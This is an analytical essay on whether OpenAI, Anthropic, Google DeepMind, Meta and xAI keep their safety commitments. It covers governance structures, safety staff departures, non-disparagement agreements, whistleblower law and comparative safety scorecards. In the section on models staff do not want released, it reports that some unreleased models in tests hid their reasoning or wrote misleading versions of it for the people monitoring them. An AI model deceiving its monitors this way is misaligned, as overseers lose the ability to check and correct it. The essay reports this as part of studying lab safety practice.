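Nobody has yet seen how a leading lab behaves under a long-term successor whose beliefs differ from the previous leader's. Co-founders still run Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two people who replaced Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 served for less than a week in total.

Invented numbers give a sense of how fragile a belief might be over the decades for which these companies say they are planning. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a committed chief executive either changes his mind or gives way to a successor who doesn't share his view. The chance that the company still has a committed leader after ten years is

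0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If the annual risk is 10%, the chance falls to 35%. A commitment that matters most when AI becomes far more powerful would depend on odds not much better than even, or worse.

Voting control by a group of founders looks like a remedy. Before its listing, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve the founders' Class F share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company's justification, quoted by KSL, was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

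This is a governance structure because it is a legal power that other stockholders cannot take away. But Anthropic defended it by pointing to who holds it, and it lapses when most of those people have gone. It is best understood as a way to preserve a particular set of beliefs. It protects those beliefs against stockholders who might replace the people who hold them, but not against those people changing their minds.

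Seven people should stay committed more reliably than one, provided they think independently. The table applies the same two annual risks to each founder separately and shows the chance that at least four of the seven remain committed after ten years.

| Annual risk that a person stops being committed | One leader still committed | At least four of seven still committed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 71% |
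| 10% | 35% | 20% |

A majority vote helps when each founder is more likely than not to stay committed, and makes things worse when each is more likely to drift. The founders' views are unlikely to be independent, because they work together, hear the same arguments and own similar amounts of the same stock. Whatever persuades one will probably persuade several, and the more closely their views move together, the more the group behaves like a single person.

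In his testimony about OpenAI's early years, Altman objected to founder control of any kind. He recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk, who wanted control of the company, what would happen to it if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Anthropic's arrangement handles succession better because it is temporary. It does less to address Altman's broader objection that good intentions are not enough to justify giving anyone such control. Nolan reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, which fairly reflects how much the company has come to depend on his judgement.

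### "Larger than the structure"

Sutskever made the most direct case for putting belief above structure. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he told jurors in May 2026, and he said nobody had ever promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. His testimony helped OpenAI's defence, because if the mission comes first, a company may be allowed, or even obliged, to replace any legal form that hinders the mission.

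This is partly right. A nonprofit that could not raise enough money to build anything would have kept its legal form and achieved very little. But someone has to judge when the structure has become an obstacle, and that will usually be the leader it was meant to restrain. One could use Sutskever's words to defend both Altman's restructuring plans and the old board's dismissal of him.

Sutskever seems to have been sincere both when he voted to dismiss Altman and when he signed the letter to bring him back, and each time he relied on his own reading of what the mission required. Toner and the staff who threatened to leave appealed to the same mission. They could not settle the disagreement through their shared belief, so the outcome depended on who could credibly threaten to leave.

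## Safety staff, dissent and departures

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave together. Staff at any lab could in principle make the same threat to get it to keep a safety commitment. But the people who care most about such commitments are usually a small minority of staff, and they have had much less success.

Staff can hold a lab to a promise by doing the work it promised. A lab that says it will test its models for dangerous abilities needs people to run the tests, and those people need computing power, access to the models and managers who will act on a bad result. Staff can also object, to managers or in public. To do so, they have to know what is going on, be able to withstand the consequences of speaking, and reach someone with the power to change the decision. Staff can also leave, which hurts a lab most when they are hard to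 replace and leave together. People who leave one at a time can do little to make the lab keep its promise except explain why they left, if they are still free to talk.

### A fifth of the computing

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and put Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, in charge. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over those four years. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

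The team never got close to the promised share of computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published one paper in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

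It is harder to establish that OpenAI broke its commitment. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. The table shows what share of OpenAI's computing each interpretation would have required in an invented example, where the company had secured 100 units in July 2023 and the amount it used doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth.

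| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Because OpenAI fixed the amount in July 2023 and kept buying chips, even the most generous interpretation would have required only a fairly small share of its computing power by the end. On the least generous one, a team receiving 1% could not have said OpenAI had broken its promise until July 2026, a year before the four-year period ends. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too.

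The managers' actions are better evidence against OpenAI than the percentage. They turned down requests from a team that was far below its promised 20%, and they closed the team after ten months. If OpenAI had published a quarterly figure for safety computing, outsiders could have seen that it was falling behind on its promise. Without one, only insiders knew, and most of them had reasons to keep quiet.

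### Why the team lost

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. According to Palazzolo in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, Leike also thought the team had too little say over the company's work. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

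Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after the November 2023 crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and they said he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If so, the company's public promise had come to depend on one man's influence. But one source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning, which would mean the team was losing those arguments even while its leader sat on the board.

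Commercial pressure explains the refusals at least as well as Altman's attitude does. OpenAI was short of chips, and the team's research would not produce anything to sell. According to Kahn's sources, Murati was among the executives who decided on the team's requests for chips. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman the previous autumn, so she is unlikely to have refused out of loyalty to him.

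That also left its members with little leverage. They were about 3% of the 770 people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, and they were studying systems that did not exist yet. If all of them had resigned on the same day, OpenAI could still have launched its next product on time. They left gradually. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had gone by August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought they were giving up individually rather than acting together.

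### Agreements not to criticise

Unlike Leike, many people who left OpenAI before him could not explain why they left, because the company made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that they had signed. OpenAI told them that anyone who refused would forfeit their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and it could also take the equity back from anyone who signed and then broke the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

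Vox revealed the terms the week Leike resigned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company power to do so. Staff and former staff protested, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the clause and telling them they would keep their equity.

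Protest got OpenAI to give up this power within days, although months of requests for chips had failed. OpenAI lost little by conceding, since by Altman's account it had never used the power. The clause also threatened everyone who owned equity, including people with no interest in AI safety, and it could have put off recruits. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

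Because of the agreements, a researcher's leaving OpenAI without complaint before May 2024 doesn't necessarily mean they were content. They may have kept quiet because they had a few million dollars at stake.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Staff pressure had its largest success at Google. In 2017 the company began helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons but keeping the option of other military work.

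The signatories were only about 4% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, far short of the near-unanimous revolt at OpenAI, but they had other advantages. Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, though executives hoped for much more later. AI specialists were scarce, so those who objected to military work could easily find well-paid jobs that didn't involve it. Google had also long let employees argue with management.

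Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, almost seven years after making it. Hassabis and James Manyika wrote at the time that, amid global competition for leadership in AI, companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security.

By then staff were in a weaker position. Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not. Alphabet's workforce had roughly doubled since 2018, to about 183,000, so a protest as large as the first would have involved about half as large a share of staff.

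Google employees who objected to weapons work also had worse alternatives than before. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and American defence agencies began using Anthropic's models the same year. An engineer who left Google over weapons could no longer assume that a leading competitor would refuse the work, which weakened the threat to leave.

Google removed the pledge partly because staff could no longer defend it, and partly because defence contracts had become more valuable and more respectable in the industry over the same years. The original protest still achieved a good deal, since a few months of pressure produced a written rule that constrained Google until well after some of the protesters had left.

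### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
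- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed

They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred AI companies from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also protects these employees when they report violations of the law. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed about their reports.

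The protection applies only if the employee goes to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover an employee who speaks to a newspaper. It also would not obviously have helped the Superalignment team, since a shortage of chips for long-term research is not a specific danger. The team would have had a better case if OpenAI had put its computing promise in a safety framework of the kind that SB 53 requires developers to follow. This gives companies another reason to keep ambitious promises out of those frameworks.

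### Three dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how unclear it remained what staff may say and to whom. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models, and the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

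OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details. That may be true, since a company that opens its systems to outside evaluators needs rules about what they can see, and the three dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses. But METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so the law would probably not have protected the employees even if OpenAI's account is wrong.

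The dismissals' effect on other staff depends on what those staff believe happened. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that the handling of their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Kreps thought a firm's culture worked because employees could tell from shared principles what managers would treat as fair. If OpenAI's researchers can't tell which conversations with METR would get them dismissed, the cautious ones will talk to METR less.

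### Closing teams and moving people

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed. In October 2024 the company disbanded a group that advised on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, as the group's leader, Miles Brundage, left. A mission alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated purpose, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved all seven members elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam had left by August, as had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year.

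In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

A lab can close a safety team and still continue the team's work. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argues for the 2024 reorganisation but grants that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers in a separate group are easy to ignore, as the Superalignment team found, and those who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it. The risk is that they then report to a manager whose main job is to produce better models.

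The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour either view. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in the July merger, and by late September OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in alignment tests. So safety staff under a research leader could still stop a flagship launch, or at least give executives grounds to stop one. What happens to a release after a bad test result is a better measure of safety culture than an organisation chart.

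David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, came to the opposite conclusion a few days later. He resigned in early October and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

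*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, finding the problems and then fixing them. That method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. Shelving one bad model doesn't answer his objection, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

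### Who is left to object

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by a group of worried people who had left OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020, and his sister Daniela. Several of the group had built OpenAI's best language models, so losing them should have hurt the lab. They also created a company where their own views about safety would prevail.

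The departures that led to Anthropic did much less to help OpenAI keep its promises. Three years later, when OpenAI's board needed employees who would support its decision to dismiss Altman, some of the people most likely to do so were running a competitor. They would have made up less than a third of the staff, but they had been senior enough to influence whom OpenAI hired. Anthropic also added to the competition that both labs now cite as a reason for moving quickly. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024.

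The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave when it declines. He gave the example of parents who move their children from a poor state school to a private one, leaving the state school with less criticism and less reason to improve. A lab's most worried researchers are in the same position, but a competitor may also offer them higher pay.

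Some departures prompt a public response. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. This started a wider debate, during which Amodei published his plan for slower development. The plan came out within days, so he had probably been working on it already, and Coxon may have affected its reception more than its contents.

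Growth weakens early norms even when nobody resigns in protest. Achiam testified in the Musk trial that he told Musk at an OpenAI meeting in February 2018, with 50 or 60 people in the room, that racing to build AGI was "reckless", and that Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's lawyers raised the episode to embarrass Musk, but it is also decent evidence of what colleagues admired at the time.

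A company of thousands cannot pass on such a norm by having everyone watch. If a firm of 770 people grows to 4,000 in three years and loses a fifth of the original group each year, only about 394 of them remain, or 10% of the staff. All of these figures except the 770 are invented, but Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Most of his colleagues had never worked there when it was a small research lab, and had learned what was normal from other recent arrivals.

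### What the shares are worth

Those newer colleagues also joined a much richer company. Achiam confirmed under cross-examination that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. If a long safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, someone with his holding would lose over $1 million on paper.

By December 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation more than 14 times that of the share sale planned for late 2023. Employees' stakes have grown by somewhat less, because issuing new shares diluted earlier holders, but a precaution that would once have cost a typical employee the price of a car might now cost as much as a house.

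Equity can also make people more independent once they have sold it. OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and someone with several million dollars in cash can afford to resign or offend a manager. The financial pressure is probably greatest just before a sale, when staff expect the money but still depend on the company for it. The staff who signed the letter in November 2023 were in this position. The pressure may return as OpenAI prepares for a listing in 2027.

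A financial stake doesn't influence everyone in the same way. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite having an enormous stake, and Kokotajlo was willing to give his up. Both cases are unusual, and a commitment is not very secure if it depends on most employees acting as Kokotajlo did.

### Models that staff do not want released

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. The article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading and drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, including some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders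 thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These are anonymous accounts from a small fraction of two large workforces, and alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a fifth of the staff or most of them. But Anthropic's employees started talking the week after a listing, which suggests that a large stake doesn't reliably silence people.

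Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed the initial training of a recent model, presumably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. Publicity from the article can't have caused the delay, which came first, but objections inside the company may have. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In both cases management and the worried staff wanted roughly the same thing, so neither case shows whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

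Some people at both labs have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would satisfy a promise not to release a dangerous model, but Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Customers and independent researchers would also be unable to examine the model, so only the company's employees and any auditors it let in could see that something was wrong. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been among the employees responsible for looking for such problems.

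## Comparing AI labs with each other and with older industries

Most outsiders can't see what a lab's safety researchers see, but they can compare what several labs have promised, published and done. If labs with a trust or a controlling nonprofit kept their commitments more often than labs that are ordinary companies, that would be evidence that governance structure matters, which one lab's record can't provide. Several teams have now scored the leading labs side by side. Older industries have much longer records of companies with unusual ownership and of good and bad safety cultures, though their circumstances differ from an AI lab's.

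### What the scores measure

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

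The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero.

This is the closest thing to a compliance test, but it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a lab may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. The method can also overstate a company's compliance. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks and press reports, so the accounts of OpenAI refusing chips to its Superalignment team could not lower its score. Many of the indicators, such as running a bug bounty or supporting AI education, also cost a large company little.

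Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from leaving out practices that other AI companies had already written down. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

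The marks for risk culture were especially low. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether their frameworks make awareness of risk part of everyday work. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for interviewing its engineering teams about early signs of danger and holding regular safety drills. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

When a company's culture is scored from its documents, a low score is weak evidence of a bad culture, and a high score may be even weaker evidence of a good one. xAI scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up and 50% for risk culture, the latter partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. But a panel that reviewed xAI more broadly in 2026 found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

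That panel worked on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses both companies' documents and their conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades for risk assessment and current harms cover the tests that companies ran and the harm that their products did, while the safety frameworks grade covers published text. The governance grade covers both documents and conduct, including a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who speak up.

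The table gives the results for the five labs that appear in both studies. The index's overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Lab | Frameworks study, overall | Frameworks study, governance | Index, overall | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | F |

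The two labs with special structures come first in every column, which is consistent with the structural explanation. But the index's governance grade partly rewards a lab for having such a structure, so it can't also be evidence that the structure works. The frameworks study has a milder form of the same problem, because it gave Anthropic 75% on one criterion for having the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.

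Meta shows how far a lab's conduct can diverge from its policy. The index gave its whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7. Yet Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke it. Reviewers lowered Meta's grade for this enforcement, which the policy alone would not have revealed.

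The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on things outsiders can document may undervalue safety culture. Axios noted that several of its reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, the French lab that came last, complained that the method penalises companies whose customers can add their own safeguards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That was too sweeping, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later.

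None of these scores measures persistence, which requires following one promise from the day a lab made it to the day it became expensive.

### Five labs, one test each

An alternative is to take one case for each lab in which keeping a commitment required a sacrifice, and check whether the lab kept it. The table below does this using four rules.

- A structure counts as special if, at the time of the test, a body that did not represent stockholders had a legal right to choose directors.
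- Professed belief is strong if the lab's leader had publicly warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, whatever he did afterwards.
- A test is an episode in which keeping a specific public commitment was costing the lab money, time or capital, or seemed likely to.
- A commitment held if its substance was still in force six months later.

| Lab | Special structure | Professed belief | Costly test | Did it hold? |
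|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Strong | Keeping the nonprofit in control, 2024–25 | Yes, after two states intervened |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Strong | Two limits on military use, 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None | Strong | Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2025 | No |
| Meta | None | Weak, with signs of change | Pledge to pause at danger thresholds, by 2026 | No |
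| xAI | None | Strong | Limit on releasing models that lie, 2025 | No |

At first glance, governance structure seems to explain the results better than professed belief. Both labs with special structures kept their commitments and the other three did not, while professed belief made no visible difference.

Five cases are too few for that conclusion. If two of the five labs kept their commitments at random, they would be the two with special structures one time in ten. The choice of tests matters more. OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's promise to pause both qualify as tests under the same rules, and both were withdrawn. For Google, one could use the staff protest of 2018 instead, since the weapons pledge that followed lasted almost seven years. With those three substitutions the pattern reverses, and Google, an ordinary listed company, becomes the only lab that kept its commitment.

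The data on each lab's legal structure also need checking. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had given up that status, so anyone who relied on its court filings would have recorded the wrong structure.

Anthropic's "yes" depends on its two limits being narrow. Reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic kept its commitment as written, but a promise to stay out of targeting altogether would have been much harder to keep.

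The table also can't show what caused a commitment to hold. For instance, it makes Anthropic's trust seem responsible for a refusal that came from the company's managers.

### Founders choose both the structure and the staff

Adding more cases to the table would not separate the effect of a lab's structure from the effect of its founders. The people who set up a trust or a nonprofit usually already worry about AI. They also hire the first staff, write the first promises and, if they stay, run the company when those promises are tested. A lab with an unusual structure might therefore keep its promises more often even if the structure had no effect.

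This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect could be. Suppose 50 of 100 labs have worried founders. Worried founders keep a costly commitment 60% of the time and other founders 20% of the time, whatever their lab's legal form. Forty of the worried founders choose a special structure, and so do 10 of the others.

| | Worried founders | Other founders | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
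| Special structure | 40 labs, 24 keep | 10 labs, 2 keep | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Ordinary company | 10 labs, 6 keep | 40 labs, 8 keep | 14 of 50 (28%) |

In this example, labs with a special structure keep their commitments almost twice as often, even though the structure has no effect. An observer who saw only the right-hand column would credit the trust with the effect of the founders' convictions. The same reasoning applies to culture, because worried founders attract worried researchers.

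The way around this is to find a case in which a lab's governance structure conflicted with what its people wanted. OpenAI's restructuring is the best case so far, because management wanted to end nonprofit control and could not. That episode is better evidence of whether structure matters than OpenAI's place in any ranking.

Differences between labs can't explain a change that all of them make. The Future of Life Institute found that the four labs that retreated from pledges to pause (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) also reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Commercial pressure is an obvious possible cause, but the same years brought a new American administration and stronger Chinese competitors, and the labs may also have learned similar things about the technology.

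The labs also react to one another's policies. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework began to allow the company to justify a release on the grounds that it added little risk to what competitors had already created. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall below it once a rival released a similar one. Under rules like these, one lab's retreat can lead to another's without any new pressure from investors. Four retreats linked in this way are not independent, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to four.

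Google DeepMind and xAI also revised their frameworks without explaining why. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw risk with an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic dropped a much bigger promise, but it published its reasons, so outsiders could dispute them.

### Can only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

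Some critics think the economics of AI determine how a lab behaves, whatever its trust or culture, and that a lab resisting economic pressure will become irrelevant.

The argument starts from the cost of computing. A lab that wants to influence how the most capable AI turns out has to build it, or at least stay close to those who do. That takes more money than donors can provide, so the lab must go to large technology companies and investors, who have to justify the spending to their own stockholders. A company like Microsoft would find it hard to defend spending billions on a model that the lab might withhold for altruistic reasons, particularly when it could fund a less cautious lab or build its own. Even a lab full of worried people therefore has to behave like one that wants the highest profit. If it doesn't, its backers move their money and computers elsewhere, its researchers follow,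 and a less careful lab takes its place.

On this view, an unusual legal structure survives only as long as it doesn't hinder the lab. People inside the lab can sincerely reason that a safe lab has to be a leading lab, and that each concession keeps it in the lead. The same view is behind the 2024 prediction that labs would discard their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient.

The argument is strongest for recurring losses. Suppose two labs start with equal budgets, and one doubles its budget every year while a commitment limits the other to multiplying its budget by 1.8. After five years, the second lab has 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the first one's budget, and the gap keeps growing. If the second lab instead loses a tenth of its budget once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays 10% behind. So a lab might easily survive a lost contract or a six-week delay, but struggle to keep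 a promise that slowed it down every year.

Much of what has happened fits the argument. OpenAI removed its profit cap while raising money. DeepMind's founders sold to Google and never got their independence back. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was almost exactly the threat the argument describes. None of the nine companies in the index is a purely charitable lab.

Several cases count against it, however. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it believed the penalties could cut its revenue by billions of dollars, and it still listed on the stock market nine months later. Its trust kept the right to a board majority through that listing, and OpenAI's nonprofit also kept its control. The two labs that came first in the index are also among the most capable. Caution has not pushed Anthropic out of the race. Its Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws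 in major operating systems and browsers.

Someone who accepts the argument can reply that these commitments survived because they were profitable. The refusal won Anthropic some customers, a reputation for safety helps it recruit, and investors wanted the shares enough to buy them without voting rights. This reply has some merit, especially about the shares. But if every kept promise is explained afterward as good business, no event could count against the argument. It helps to ask what a profit-seeking lab would have done at the time. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI announced its own agreement almost at once, which suggests that an experienced competitor thought signing was the better deal.

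The top labs' better grades may also reflect wealth more than caution, since a rich lab can pay for more tests and write longer reports. In the index's table, none of them scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The argument is compatible with good practice that costs little compared with revenue, but not with a lab keeping a commitment that costs a great deal.

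A weaker version of the argument holds up better. A frontier lab has to raise money from people who expect a return, which rules out some commitments, probably including an open-ended pause while rivals continue. But that doesn't mean the lab must do whatever is most profitable. Investors who badly want a stake in a company will accept less control and some sacrifices. They are likely to be most tolerant while a lab is doing well, so a commitment that depends on their tolerance would be at risk in a bad year.

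### Companies that belong to foundations

Nonprofits have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for generations, so there is far more evidence about this arrangement than OpenAI's history provides. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define enterprise foundations as independent, self-governing bodies that own companies but have no owners. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen gives Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Carlsberg as examples of companies that pursue ambitious environmental and social aims while leading their markets. He adds that the model needs exceptional leadership and robust governance, so even one of its main advocates does not think the legal form is enough on its own.

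The most useful data come from Denmark. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, asked whether foundation ownership leads companies to take a longer view. They found that foundation ownership was much more stable than other kinds. Foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour and survived longer.

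The theory behind the study is close to Kreps's account of corporate culture. Thomsen and colleagues argue that a company can gain by committing to keep its unwritten promises, even when breaking one would raise profits. For instance, employees are more loyal if they trust the company not to dismiss them for a quick gain. A foundation makes such promises more believable because its charter obliges it to own the company for the long run. In this account, the ownership structure supports the culture by giving staff a reason to trust the company's norms.

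This counts against the idea that a company must serve ordinary investors to succeed. It transfers less well to a lab's safety commitments, mainly because a Danish industrial foundation's most important goal is to preserve its company. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, which in Toner's view could even mean letting the company be destroyed. A company's long survival is a success for a Danish foundation, but it would not show whether OpenAI's nonprofit was doing its job. A foundation that protects its company above all else might be the owner least likely to halt a profitable but dangerous product.

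Another difference is that the leading AI labs still need enormous sums from investors. Low debt and patience suit a brewer or a drug company that can fund its growth from profits. If a foundation controlled a frontier lab and refused outside capital, it would keep its independence, but the lab would probably fall behind its competitors.

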